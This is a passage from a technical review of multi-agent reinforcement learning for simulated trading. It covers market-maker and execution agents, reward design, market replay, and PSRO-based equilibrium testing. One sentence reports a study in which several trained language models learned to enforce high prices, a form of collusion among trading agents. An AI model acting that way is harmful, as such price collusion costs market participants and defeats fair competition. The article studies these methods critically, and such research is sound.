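| Almost 100% | 2.00 | 4.00 | B |

When a few traders of one type, A or B, are added to a market full of the other, the newcomers do clearly better. Both results are correct, but each measures only how well a trader does against one fixed set of opponents. Averaging over all mixes, as Snashall and Cliff did, gives A and B 3.50 each and hides that each is much better than the other in some markets.

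If traders switch to whichever rule earns more, the population moves towards an even split, where nobody gains by switching. Researchers can compute such an equilibrium for more than two strategies and use it as a fairer set of opponents. Wright and Wellman (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, conclude that zero-intelligence traders are generally suitable for market studies if their settings are in equilibrium with one another. That conclusion does not make a win over zero-intelligence traders with arbitrary settings more informative.

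### When every trader adapts

Switching between two rules is a crude form of adaptation. Cliff's *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) replaces a list of rules with a single number, s, from −1 to 1. A trader behaves like Shaver at −1, like a zero-intelligence trader at 0 and like Giveaway at 1. Values in between mix these behaviours, so a trader can gradually become more or less eager to trade.

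When all the traders adjust s at the same time, the best value for one depends on the values the others have chosen. *Exploring Coevolutionary Dynamics of Competitive Arms-Races* (2021) adjusts s by a simple method called hill climbing. In its smallest version, a trader tries its current s for a while, then a slightly different one, and keeps whichever earned more. If the other traders change between the two trials, the comparison is unfair because the two values were tested in different markets. This is the same non-stationarity problem, even though no neural networks are involved. *Nonstationary Continuum-Armed Bandit Strategies for Automated Trading in a Simulated Financial Market* (2022) proposes a method for adapting s that is meant to outperform the hill climber.

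Profits cannot show whether such a population is improving. In the market with ten buyers and ten sellers, the limit prices cap total profit at 500 even if every trader becomes better at bargaining, and any gain for the buyers would be a loss for the sellers. Researchers therefore have to test the current traders against saved copies of earlier ones, and even then a win might mean only that the new traders do well against those particular opponents.

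Traders' skill may also affect the whole market in ways that testing one trader would not show. Chen, Zeng and Yu let traders evolve their own programs and made some more intelligent by giving them more candidate programs to choose from. Making traders more intelligent raised the market's efficiency, but increasing the number of intelligent traders lowered it.

### FinEvo's changing population

*FinEvo* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to modern trading programs. Its simulated market has 20 types of trader. Some follow rules, some forecast prices with neural networks, some use reinforcement learning methods such as PPO, and some ask a language model to interpret the news. The traders' orders determine the price, and the traders adapt as they trade. Zou and colleagues object to the usual test, in which a strategy trades alone on recorded prices that don't respond to its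 orders.

The share of each type changes in three ways. Selection increases the share of types whose estimated long-run value is above average. Innovation pulls all the shares towards a randomly drawn mix, which keeps rare types from disappearing. Perturbation adds random changes. Suppose a type has 10% of the population and a value 0.4 above average. If the strength of selection is 0.5, selection adds 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.02, or two percentage points. If the random mix gives the type 5% and the strength of innovation is 0.1, innovation removes half a percentage point. The type ends the step at 11.5%, before perturbation.

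Zou and colleagues ran each setting 128 times. In one experiment they added strongly good or bad news between 12:00 and 13:30. Good news shifted some of a dominant language-model trader's share to several other types. Bad news concentrated the population in two other language-model types. In a simulation of 7 July 2025 with real news, two forecasting networks, TimeMixer and Informer, made large profits, while most types, including the PPO trader, lost money.

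These results show that the ranking changes with the news, but they are weaker evidence for the study's main claim, that the ranking depends on competitors. The news experiments change the news and the population together. Running the same day again without TimeMixer would show more directly how much the other traders' results depend on it. Competition also affects selection only indirectly, because the target payoff in the equation for long-run value depends on outside signals and not on the other types' shares.

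The 128 runs for 7 July all used the same day's news, so they show how much chance matters in the simulator, not whether TimeMixer would win on another day. The profit figures also need care, because the PPO trader lost money but had a high positive Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to its variability that is normally negative for a losing trader. The language-model traders used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so their rankings are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

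Zou and colleagues also describe types of trader as cooperating when their results rise and fall together. Two traders that both buy when prices rise would look like cooperators on this measure even if each ignored the other.

### Learned market makers as opponents

Learned traders can also serve as fixed opponents. In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, Fernández Vicente (2025) used deep Q-learning to train market makers in the ABIDES simulator, some alone and others in a group of three. A further experiment placed trained market makers in a market with one that was still learning. Frozen opponents like these are harder to beat than a random trader, but they are still a fixed population.

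The thesis also trains market makers against zero, one, five and seven learned rivals, then follows how each one fares in later trading. The number of rivals should matter a great deal. A market maker that trains alone has no reason to quote narrow spreads, because nobody undercuts it, and it would probably lose most of its orders in a crowded market. To address this, Fernández Vicente keeps several trained policies and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. This lets a market maker adjust as competitors come and go, provided that at least one stored policy suits its current rivals.

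## A market maker and an execution agent trained on replayed Amazon orders

Fernández Vicente's market makers learned in a market generated by other programs, whereas Mohl and colleagues trained their agents on recorded orders from a real market. Their simulator, JaxMARL-HFT, resubmits the roughly 400 million orders that traders sent for Amazon shares in 2024, and the learning agents add their own. In the experiment they published in November 2025, one market maker and one execution agent learned at the same time. Each did better than a standard rule for the same job, though the market maker did so mostly by not trading and still lost money.

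### One step of the simulator

The simulator measures time in messages, such as new orders and cancellations. Each step contains 100 recorded messages and runs as follows:

1. Each agent chooses an action, which the simulator turns into orders. It also prepares cancellations for the agent's unfilled orders from the step before.
2. The simulator shuffles the agents' messages, so that no agent gains by always going first.
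3. It puts these messages in front of the next 100 recorded ones.
4. A matching engine, which Frey, Sapora and colleagues (2023) presented in *JAX-LOB*, processes the whole sequence by price-time priority.
5. The simulator calculates each agent's reward and what it observes next.

An episode lasts 64 steps, or 6,400 recorded messages. Over a year's trading hours, 400 million messages average about 68 per second, so an average step takes about 1.5 seconds and an average episode just over 90 seconds. The execution agent has to buy or sell 600 shares per episode. At each step it chooses a size of 10, 20 or 50 shares and one of four prices: the best price on the other side of the book (where the order trades at once), the mid price, the best price on its own side, or one further back.

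The market maker always quotes 10 shares and picks from eight options. It can stay out of the market, quote two or four ticks away from the best prices on both sides, or quote one tick inside the spread. (A tick is the smallest price step, one cent for Amazon.) The other four options are lopsided, such as quoting five ticks away from the best price on one side and one tick inside the spread on the other.

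Both agents learn by independent PPO, and each one's network has a recurrent layer that lets it remember earlier steps of the episode.

### What the speed buys

JaxMARL-HFT runs the market and the training on the same graphics processor (GPU), which avoids moving data between processors. It simulates about 4,000 markets in parallel, and a year of Amazon order messages takes up only 4 gigabytes of the GPU's memory. Mohl and colleagues report training up to 240 times faster than with comparable software.

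The figure of 240 applies to markets with ten learning market makers and ten learning execution agents. The only other program in the comparison that could train so many learners at once was a version of the simulator that Mohl and colleagues wrote for ordinary processors. With one learner of each type, as in the Amazon experiment, the gain was roughly 5- to 35-fold.

Training speed matters here because the signal in trading data is weak. An agent needs a lot of experience to tell a good quote from a lucky one, and researchers need many runs to find settings that train stably. Fast training also makes it easier to repeat a run with new random seeds or train a new opponent against a finished policy. Mohl and colleagues used the speed mainly to compare reward functions, action sets and penalties.

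### What a recording cannot do

Market replay, also called backtesting, is the most common way to test a trading strategy. It uses real orders, but the traders who sent them made their decisions without the agent in the market.

Suppose the lowest offer for Amazon is 100 shares at $180.01, the next is at $180.02, and an agent buys the 100 shares. A recorded buyer who originally got those shares now pays $180.02, or waits in the book if the order's limit is $180.01. So the agent has some effect, but the next recorded sellers still offer shares at the prices they chose in 2024 without seeing its purchase, and the price tends to return to its recorded path.

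Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, replayed an hour of recorded orders and inserted a single market order twice as large as the best quote. The mid price jumped and then moved back towards the path it would have taken without the order. They then ran a similar test in a simulated market with 100 zero-intelligence traders, who could react to the order, and the price settled at a new level. The second test used a different rule for the size of the order, so the two results are not directly comparable. They note that the lasting effect fits existing models of price impact better, but they do not conclude that either method is superior, because simulated traders may be unrealistic in other ways.

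Replay includes most of the temporary impact of an execution agent's trades but little of the permanent impact, so fast selling looks cheaper than it is.

Replay is more defensible for small orders. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) argues that it should be accurate if the agent's orders are too small to change later order flow much. An order for 600 Amazon shares probably meets this condition. But two agents this small usually have little effect on each other either, which weakens the experiment as a study of learners who affect each other. They interact mainly when one has the best quote as the other trades.

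Other simulators generate order flow that responds to the agents' trades. In *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (2025), a learning market maker trades against a TWAP trader in an order book driven by a Hawkes process, a random process in which each event, including an agent's trade, changes how likely later events are.

### What the agents earn rewards for

When the execution agent is selling, its reward for each sale has two terms. The first is the number of shares times the difference between the sale price and the volume-weighted average price of all trades in the same step. The second, weighted by λ, is the number of shares times the difference between that average and the mid price at the start of the episode. If the agent sells 10 shares at $180.03 when the average is $180.01 and the starting price was $180.10, the first term is 10 × 0.02 = $0.20 and the second is 10 × (−0.09) = −$0.90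 before weighting. With λ = 1, the reward would be −$0.70, the full shortfall against the starting price.

Mohl and colleagues set λ to 0, so the agent in the example earns +$0.20. The agent therefore learns to trade at good prices within each step but gets no signal about whether to sell before a fall. Frey and colleagues had made the same choice because price drift is much harder to learn from. A separate penalty applies to shares the agent has not traded by the end.

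The market maker's reward includes the distance between its trade prices and the mid price, so buying 10 shares at $179.98 when the mid price is $180.00 earns $0.20. Mohl and colleagues tried two reward functions. The better one, from earlier work by Spooner and Savani, also includes gains and losses on shares the agent holds, but counts only a fraction of the gains. If that fraction is one half and the agent holds 10 shares, a five-cent rise adds $0.25 and a five-cent fall subtracts $0.50. A further penalty grows with the square of the holding. Discounting gains and penalizing holdings both discourage gambling on the price, and neither reduces the reward of an agent that never holds any shares.

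### The Avellaneda-Stoikov formula

The market maker's benchmark comes from *High-frequency trading in a limit order book* (Avellaneda and Stoikov, 2008), which models a risk-averse dealer who must value its holdings at the mid price when trading ends. The dealer sets its quotes in two stages.

It begins by working out what the asset is worth to it personally, given what it already holds. This reservation price is

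r = s − qγσ²(T − t),

where s is the mid price, q is the number of shares held, γ is the dealer's risk aversion, σ² is the variance of the price per unit of time and T − t is the time left. A dealer with many shares values one more of them below the market price, because it would add to the risk.

The dealer then places its two quotes at equal distances from r, with a total gap of

γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k).

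The constant k measures how quickly the number of customers falls as quotes move away from the mid price. If γ is very small, the gap is close to 2/k, which maximises expected profit when risk does not matter.

Avellaneda and Stoikov's example uses s = 100, σ = 2, γ = 0.1, k = 1.5 and T = 1. At the start, γσ² = 0.4 and the gap is 0.4 + 1.29 = 1.69. The table gives the resulting quotes at a mid price of 100.

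| Shares held | Time left | Reservation price | Buys at | Sells at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100.00 | 99.15 | 100.85 |
| 2 | 1 | 99.20 | 98.35 | 100.05 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 99.60 | 98.85 | 100.35 |
| −2 | 1 | 100.80 | 99.95 | 101.65 |

In the second row, the dealer holds two shares and offers to sell at only five cents above the mid price. Under the model's assumptions, customers then buy from it about 11 times as often as they sell to it, so its holdings soon shrink.

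In 1,000 simulations with these values, the rule earned 65.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6. A dealer that kept the same average gap but always centred it on the mid price earned 68.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 12.7. The rule earned slightly less, with much less risk, as Avellaneda and Stoikov intended.

This makes the formula an awkward benchmark for Mohl and colleagues, who score market makers by average portfolio value (cash plus the value of any shares held), which the formula was not designed to maximise. It also ignores informed traders, because its model assumes that the mid price moves at random regardless of who has just traded. In real Amazon data, some sellers arrive just before the price falls, and a market maker that follows the formula keeps buying from them. The benchmark's result also depends on γ, σ and k, whose values Mohl and colleagues do not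 report.

### Four pairings

After training, Mohl and colleagues tested every combination of a learned or fixed market maker with a learned or fixed execution agent. The fixed execution agent used TWAP, and the fixed market maker used the Avellaneda-Stoikov formula. This is more informative than testing against a single opponent because it separates a policy's quality from the difficulty of its opponent.

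Both learned agents beat their benchmarks. On average, the execution agent's costs were up to a fifth of a tick lower than TWAP's. If that saving is per share, it comes to about $1.20 on a 600-share order worth about $108,000 at $180 a share. The agent traded much faster than TWAP. Mohl and colleagues suggest it saved money by placing some of its orders inside or behind the spread instead of taking the best price on the other side. Because replay understates the lasting impact of fast trading, part of this advantage might disappear in a market that reacts to its trades.

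The execution agent did worse against the learned market maker than against the fixed one. Mohl and colleagues see this as a sign of the indirect market impact that multi-agent training should capture, and leave a closer study for later. The learned market maker could have found a way to exploit the execution agent, but a simpler explanation is that it rarely quotes. The fixed market maker, which follows the formula, keeps quoting, sometimes at prices that lose it money, and an execution agent can benefit from those quotes. Losing them would raise the execution agent's costs even if the new market maker had learned nothing about its opponent.

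### Beating a yardstick and losing money

None of the market makers made a net profit. The better ones lost about 0.2 ticks on average, although training had converged on both the training data and separate validation data. Mohl and colleagues found that the agent used only three of its eight options. Most often it did not trade. Otherwise it chose one of the two lopsided options that put one quote five ticks back and the other inside the spread. Only the quote inside the spread is likely to trade, so the agent was hardly making a market in the usual sense.

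A policy can win this comparison by trading less, as an invented example shows. A fixed market maker trades 200 shares in an episode and loses half a cent on each, or $1.00 in total. A learned one trades 10 shares and loses a whole cent on each, or $0.10 in total. The learned policy finishes 90 cents ahead, although it loses twice as much per share. A program that never sent an order would beat both, because it would lose nothing. In Mohl and colleagues' comparison, the learned market maker lost less than the formula did, but a policy of doing nothing would have been a harder test.

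Mohl and colleagues attribute the lack of trading to the reward. It is not adjusted for the volume traded, so an agent that expects to lose on most trades does best by avoiding them. When they gave the market maker an action set that forced it to quote at every step, it did much worse.

Mohl and colleagues also suspect that the queue contributes to the losses. They describe a step in which an order stays in the book if the agent repeats it at the same price. In discussing the results, however, they write that the simulator cancels the agent's earlier orders at every step, and they assume that this makes profitable market making harder. An agent that keeps losing its place mostly waits at the back of the queue. Suppose 300 shares are ahead of it at the best buying price. It buys only after sellers have used up those 300, which often happens just before the price falls, so a disproportionate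 share of its trades are bad ones. They leave a redesign for future work.

Mohl and colleagues deliberately kept the action sets small. They report that stable training is difficult with general-purpose actions and with observations of the whole order book, and they describe their results as preliminary and dependent on carefully designed actions and rewards. A market maker with eight actions can learn at most which of the eight is best in each situation.

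The four pairings also involve only one learned policy and one fixed rule on each side, so the ranking could change with other opponents, as it could with rule-based traders. Each learned agent faced the partner it had trained with. Mohl and colleagues do not report pairing it with a partner from a separate training run, which would show whether it had adapted to its original partner's habits. They also do not say which days the validation data cover, or whether they tested the four pairings on that data.

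Stable training here is also weak evidence that independent PPO copes well with non-stationarity. Each step adds a few messages from the agents to 100 recorded ones that never change, and the market maker soon stops sending most of its messages. By the end of training, the execution agent therefore faces a nearly stationary market.

Mohl and colleagues plan to measure how much the learned agents affect the price and to move to more general actions and observations. They also suggest replacing the recorded messages with a generative model that can respond to the agents, or removing the messages after training to see what prices the agents produce on their own. In that last test the agents would have to supply every order, so a market maker that usually stays out would probably leave the book nearly empty.

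### Market making on five-minute bets

Lejmi's *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (October 2026) addresses the problem of the idle market maker. It uses the same simulator with data from Polymarket, an exchange for bets on future events. Each contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of $0.60 implies a probability of about 60%. Lejmi chose contracts on whether Bitcoin's price will be higher or lower after five minutes.

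Polymarket publishes the total size of the orders at each price, but the simulator needs individual orders, so Lejmi reconstructed them. A rise in the total becomes a new order. A fall becomes a trade if the exchange recorded one, and a cancellation otherwise. The data don't identify which order was cancelled, so the reconstruction removes one from the queue at random. The market maker's place in the queue, and therefore which of its orders trade, depends partly on these random choices.

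The agents trained on recordings from four days in April and May 2026. Lejmi held out a fifth day, 11 June, for testing. Splitting by whole days is sensible, because two contracts five minutes apart share the same Bitcoin movements and many of the same traders. If one were in the training data and the other in the test, an agent could score well by memorizing what happened that day.

Lejmi reports that the original market maker of Mohl and colleagues chose not to trade 61.1% to 97.7% of the time across three random seeds. In Lejmi's early experiments, removing the no-trade option did not help because the agent then quoted so far from the best prices that nothing traded. Scaling the reward by traded volume, a remedy Lejmi credits to Mohl and colleagues, did not work either.

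The redesigned market maker observes five price levels on each side of the book and recent trading, while the original observed only the spread and its own holdings. It has 17 quoting options instead of nine, some of which quote on only one side. Its holdings cannot exceed four units, and it must stop opening positions after a large loss. These limits replace the penalty for holding a position, so the agent no longer earns a better reward by holding nothing.

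Lejmi also split the job between two learning agents, a quoter that sets prices and a risk manager that closes positions. In the simplest version, the quoter earns the spread on each trade and the risk manager takes any later gains and losses on the position. The quoter then has no reason to avoid better-informed customers, because the risk manager takes the resulting losses.

Two changes address this. One gives each agent 70% of its own reward plus 15% of the pair's total. The other, called a markout, adjusts the quoter's reward for price changes over the next five steps. If the quoter buys at $0.50 with the mid price at $0.51, it earns one tick. If the mid price then falls to $0.47, the markout subtracts 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 ticks, leaving a net of −0.2 ticks on the trade.

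The table gives the results on held-out data. The last column is calculated from the others and is approximate, because Lejmi may have measured trading volume during training.

| Market maker | Result per episode (ticks) | Variation late in training | Units traded per step | Steps with no trade chosen | Loss per unit traded (ticks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, retrained | −46.1 | 19.4 | 0.056 | 19.2% | 3.3 |
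| Redesigned single agent | −9.6 | 3.1 | 0.032 | 4.4% | 1.2 |
| Two agents, separate rewards | −72.3 | 17.6 | 0.112 | 1.6% | 2.6 |
| Two agents, partly shared rewards | −41.0 | 12.3 | 0.068 | 4.7% | 2.4 |
| Two agents, markout | −5.9 | 3.5 | 0.032 | 20.4% | 0.7 |
| Two agents, both changes and a loss limit | −4.3 | 1.7 | 0.022 | 19.7% | 0.8 |

All six lost money on average, so doing nothing would again have beaten them. The redesigned single agent still improved on the original, since it lost less in total and per unit while abstaining from trading much less often. Lejmi acknowledges that the experiment cannot show which change was responsible, because the observations, options and risk limits all changed at once.

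The gains from the two-agent designs are harder to interpret. Lejmi proposes treating a better result as withdrawal from trading if the no-trade share rises sharply with it. By that test, the gain from the markout looks doubtful, since the no-trade share rose from 1.6% to 20.4% and volume fell by more than two thirds. But the loss per unit also fell, from 2.6 ticks to 0.7, so the quoter seems to have chosen its trades better as well as traded less. The last design has the best total because it traded less, and its loss per unit was about the same as with the markout alone.

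In a separate test on 48 held-out stretches of trading, Lejmi ran the final policies without randomness. The two designs with the markout made small profits, averaging 2.8 and 1.4 ticks, and lost money in six and eight stretches respectively. Lejmi does not treat this as evidence of a profitable strategy. The held-out set contains 1,152 stretches, but they come from 96 five-minute markets on one day, and each market appears twice, once for the contract on a rise and once for the contract on a fall. Many stretches therefore repeat much the same price movements.

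Each design also had only one training run. A random seed sets a network's starting weights and the random choices it makes while learning, and the same design can produce very different results with different seeds. When Tran and Yu trained nine language models in the same way, only four learned to enforce high prices, so a single run could have supported either conclusion. The variation column in Lejmi's table measures how much one run fluctuated near its end, so it doesn't show how much results vary between seeds. With new seeds, the gap between −46.1 and −9.6 may well remain, but the gap between −5.9 and −4.3 could easily reverse.

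The simulator charges no trading fees, although Polymarket's rules include them. Arora and Malpani (2026), whose replay benchmark *PredictionMarketBench* models fees, stress that results on prediction markets depend critically on them. When a strategy's profit or loss is only a few ticks, even a small fee could matter more than the choice of design. Replay is also a less plausible assumption here than for Amazon, because Polymarket's order books are thin and other traders would be more likely to notice the agent's quotes.

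Every design, including the retrained original, learned alongside an execution agent that was also learning. Lejmi kept the execution agent because an adaptive opponent should be more demanding than recorded orders, and expected training against one to make the market makers more robust. Lejmi prepared a control without the execution agent but cut it from the study. The control would have shown whether training against another learner improved the market makers, hurt them or made almost no difference among the 400 recorded messages in each step.

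## Training one trader at a time and measuring what a newcomer could gain

Lejmi's market makers, like the one Mohl and colleagues trained, always had a partner that was learning too. The main alternative to concurrent training is to train one trader at a time against frozen opponents and to keep every trader that results. The best-known version is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. An oracle here is any method for finding a best response, and PSRO uses deep reinforcement learning. The procedure runs as follows:

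1. Start with a small pool of policies, such as a single zero-intelligence rule.
2. Simulate the market with different combinations of policies from the pool, and record the average profit of each policy in a table.
3. Compute a Nash equilibrium of this table, which gives each policy a probability.
4. Let frozen opponents draw their policies with these probabilities, and train a new policy to earn as much as possible against them.
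5. Add the new policy to the pool and return to step 2. Stop when new policies earn hardly more than the equilibrium does, or when the computing budget runs out.

The extra profit the new policy earns in step 4 is an estimate of regret. Concurrent training produces no such estimate unless researchers add a separate test.

Steps 2 and 3 on their own are older than PSRO. Researchers call this approach empirical game-theoretic analysis because the payoff table comes from simulations rather than a formula. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces it back more than twenty years and describes financial trading as perhaps its most common application. In 2009, Schvartzman and Wellman combined such tables with reinforcement learning, using Q-learning to find new traders for simulated auctions until it could no longer improve on the equilibrium.

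### Four Kyle traders with a pool

When four informed traders in the Kyle market all switched to their best responses at once, with λ fixed at 0.4 and v = 1, their orders moved further from the equilibrium order of 0.50 in every round. The next table shows what the pool adds by applying PSRO to the same traders, with step 4 calculated exactly.

| Round | Orders in the pool | Equilibrium over the pool | Average order | Best response | Regret |
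|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | Always 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.0250 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.35 | 0.60 two thirds of the time, otherwise 0.35 | 0.517 | 0.475 | 0.0063 |
| 3 | 0.60, 0.35, 0.475 | Always 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.538 | 0.0016 |
| 4 | 0.60, 0.35, 0.475, 0.538 | 0.475 two thirds of the time, otherwise 0.538 | 0.496 | 0.506 | 0.0004 |

In round 2, a trader whose three rivals follow the equilibrium mix earns 0.084 whether it orders 0.60 or 0.35. An order of 0.475 would earn 0.090, so that order joins the pool. Regret falls by three quarters each round.

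The traders settle because they do not all abandon the old order as soon as a better one appears. If each new policy trained only against the latest one, the orders would swing further and further from equilibrium, as they did when all four traders responded at once. If each new policy instead trained against all the earlier ones with equal weight, a method from 1951 called fictitious play, the average order would be 0.600, then 0.475, 0.496 and 0.498.

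The choice of training opponents therefore matters a lot, and Wellman and colleagues describe PSRO's flexibility on this point as its main innovation. A policy trained only against the pool's current equilibrium, the obvious choice, may do badly against other opponents. Lanctot and colleagues proposed a variant in which every earlier policy keeps some minimum probability of being chosen as an opponent. Researchers have since suggested many other rules, and nobody knows which is best for a given game.

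### Why the measured gain is too small

PSRO can also get worse before it gets better. Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which two players each choose one of four strategies. The table shows what one player earns for each pair of strategies.

| Own strategy | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 | Other plays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
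| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Strategy 4 is always the best choice, so the only equilibrium is for both players to use it. If the pool starts with strategy 1, both players earn 1, and a perfect learner discovers that strategy 4 would earn 4, so the regret is 3. Once strategy 4 is in the pool, both players choose it and neither can gain by switching, so PSRO needs only one successful training run.

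Now suppose that the learner is weaker and finds only the next strategy up. Against strategy 1 it finds strategy 2, which gains 1, although the true regret is 3. Both players then use strategy 2. The learner finds strategy 3, which again gains 1, although strategy 4 would have gained 4. Once both players use strategy 3, the true regret is 5. A researcher who stopped after these two small gains would have a larger pool of strategies but a higher regret than at the start.

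The gain from a trained newcomer is a lower bound on regret, since the newcomer cannot earn more on average than the best response. The true regret may be much larger, for example if the researchers do not allow the newcomer to take the most profitable actions.

This bound applies to the newcomer's true average profit. An estimate from a limited number of simulations can also be too high by luck, especially if researchers train many newcomers and report only the best one.

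### An early test of supposed equilibria

Wright (2016), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, faced all these problems in a simulated order book with 25 zero-intelligence traders and one market maker. Elaine Wah and Michael Wellman had earlier found equilibria among 13 settings of the zero-intelligence rule. In one equilibrium, each trader demanded a random profit of up to 250 with a probability of about 69% and up to 500 otherwise. But the equilibrium accounted only for those 13 settings, so another strategy might have earned more.

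Wright replaced one of the 25 traders with a learner and kept the others fixed. The learner observed how much it would earn by buying or selling immediately and how much time was left, which gave 324 possible situations. In each, it chose one of five profit demands or sent no order. A coin toss at each visit decided whether it had to buy or sell, as it did for the other traders. The learner also trained against arbitrary mixes of zero-intelligence traders, to check that it could find a better strategy where one probably existed.

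The table shows average profits for the fixed traders and for the best learned policies, with 95% confidence intervals where Wright gives them.

| Steps in the market | Average visits per trader | Supposed equilibrium | Learner against it | Learner free to buy or sell | Arbitrary mix | Learner against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 64 | 66 ± 3 | 118 | 55 | 61 ± 3 |
| 4,000 | 2 | 232 | 242 ± 13 | 385 | 194 | 232 ± 13 |
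| 1,000 | 5 | 427 | 423 ± 21 | 561 | 432 | 472 ± 21 |

The learner gained 9% to 20% against the arbitrary mixes but made no significant gain against the supposed equilibria. Wright concludes that those equilibria probably have little regret. The comparison with arbitrary mixes is useful because without it the lack of a significant gain would mean very little. But it shows only that the learner could find large gains, and the confidence intervals don't rule out gains of 7%, 10% and 4% in the three markets.

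Some learned policies appeared to beat the equilibrium at first. The advantage disappeared when Wright simulated them more often, because they had been the luckiest of many candidates. Researchers can avoid this error by choosing the policy with one set of simulations and measuring its profit with another.

The experiment also included a planning method that simulates possible futures before every order. In the third market it earned 245, while a trader choosing at random earned 382. A researcher who had used only this method would have found no profitable deviation and might have concluded that almost any set of opponents was in equilibrium.

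In the column for the learner that chose its own side, profit nearly doubled in the market where traders visit less than once on average, so the result depends heavily on the rules for the newcomer. A trader with only one visit may have a good opportunity to buy and none to sell, and the coin toss often makes it miss that opportunity. Wright considers the coin toss fairer because the other traders also face it. But real traders decide whether to buy or sell, and if the model allowed that, the supposed equilibria would have very high regret.

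### PyMarketSim

Mascioli and colleagues ran a similar test with a more powerful learner and then built a pool. Their simulator, PyMarketSim, has 25 traders who each buy or sell one unit at a time over 2,000 steps. They all estimate the same underlying value of the asset, and each also has private reasons to want more or fewer units. A coin toss again decides whether a trader buys or sells at each visit.

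A zero-intelligence trader in this market demands a random profit, but accepts a smaller one if it can trade immediately and get at least a set fraction of its demand. The learned trader, a trained response order network (TRON), chooses both the demand and the fraction, each from 21 options. For example, if it demands 200 with a fraction of 0.8, it accepts an immediate profit of 160 or more, so it trades at once when the best price in the book would earn it 170. Its choices can depend on the best prices, its holdings and the time left, and a recurrent network lets it remember earlier visits.

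In each of three markets, Mascioli and colleagues fixed 24 zero-intelligence traders at the equilibrium settings from earlier studies and trained one TRON in 3 million simulations.

| Market | Average visits per trader | Zero-intelligence profit | TRON profit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 106 | 114 | 8 (8%) |
| B | 10 | 152 | 170 | 18 (12%) |
| C | 24 | 1,259 | 1,402 | 143 (11%) |

These gains put a lower bound on the regret of the old equilibria. They also cast doubt on Wright's negative results, because markets A and B have the same arrival rates and size of price shocks as Wright's. The TRON trained in 30 times as many simulations and could respond to more information. However, the markets differ in length and in how quickly the asset's value returns to its average, and PyMarketSim's had no market maker, so we cannot be sure that the better learner explains the difference.

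Mascioli and colleagues then ran PSRO in market C with two learning positions and 23 fixed zero-intelligence traders. The pool started with only the zero-intelligence rule. The first TRON gained 143, and after it joined the pool, the zero-intelligence rule had zero probability in the equilibrium. Later TRONs gained less and less, and after a few rounds the estimated regret was negligible.

This is a weak test of whether learning traders reach an equilibrium together. Each learner has 24 opponents, and 23 of them never change, so adding a policy to the pool can change at most one opponent. Every round is therefore almost the same training problem that the first TRON had already solved. Mascioli and colleagues acknowledge that the quick convergence may be due to the small number of learners. They suggest, but did not try, letting the zero-intelligence traders adjust their settings after every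 round.

The low regret also applies only to the two learning positions. Any of the 23 other traders could probably earn more by switching to a TRON, since the first TRON earned 143 more than they did, so the market as a whole is probably far from equilibrium.

A successor from 2025, *A Transformer Architecture for Learning Trading Strategies*, replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which is better at using information from long ago. The new traders earned more than TRONs in several simulated markets. An estimate of regret depends on the best learner that researchers have tried, so a better learner can show that a small estimate was too low. If a transformer also beat the final pool in market C, for example, its gain would show that the regret there was never negligible.

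### The cost of a growing pool

The main advantage of PSRO is that each learner has a fixed target, because its opponents draw from the same policies with the same probabilities throughout a training run. The opponents' behaviour changes only between runs. If a new policy changes the equilibrium sharply, the next learner may face very different opponents and lose much of what its predecessor learned. The minimum probability for earlier policies also reduces this problem.

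This stability requires many separate training runs. In market C, 25 traders make about 24 visits each, or 600 per simulation. At the 15,000 trader actions per second that Mascioli and colleagues report, 3 million simulations take about 33 hours, not counting network updates. Ten such rounds would take two weeks, although researchers can spread the simulations across many machines. Concurrent training needs only one run, which updates all the policies.

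Filling in the payoff table can take even more computation. With two learning positions and ten policies, there are 55 combinations to simulate, because it doesn't matter which position uses which policy. If all 25 traders could choose among the ten policies, there would be 52,451,256 combinations. Wah and Wellman's study made a similar problem manageable by having groups of traders switch policies together, which turned a game with 25 players into one with five. With ten policies, this requires 7,150 combinations. Wright warns that an equilibrium of the smaller game may not be an equilibrium in the full market.

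Each entry in the table is also an average over random simulations, and errors in these averages can make the table show equilibria that the game doesn't have. Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with 100 randomly generated auction games, each with 27 combinations of strategies. With 100 simulations per combination, many of the apparent equilibria were false, and the number of false ones fell steadily as the simulations increased to 1,000. Running more simulations isn't always practical, though. In a supply-chain game from a research competition, a single simulation took seven hours of processor time.

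Even with a perfect table, the result is an equilibrium only among the policies in the pool. Wellman and colleagues note that there is usually no strong theoretical link between this equilibrium and one of the full game, so confidence in it depends mostly on experiments. The training step is useful even without a pool. Cheridito and colleagues in effect used it once when they retrained their buyer against frozen opponents, but they did not then retrain the opponents against the new buyer.

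### A pool of investors that never meet

*EvoNash-MARL* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses PSRO's weighting step to decide how much to invest in the US stock market. It keeps a population of 16 policies, replaces weak ones with variations on strong ones and sometimes adds a policy trained to do well where the current mixture does badly. The final investment is a weighted average of the policies' recommendations.

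Each policy makes its decisions on recorded prices, without trading with the others. The payoff of policy i against policy j is i's average profit minus j's. If one policy earns 0.08% a day and another 0.03%, the payoffs are +0.05 and −0.05 percentage points. The policy with the highest average profit therefore beats all the others, and the equilibrium is to use it all the time. Ranking the policies by average profit would give the same answer.

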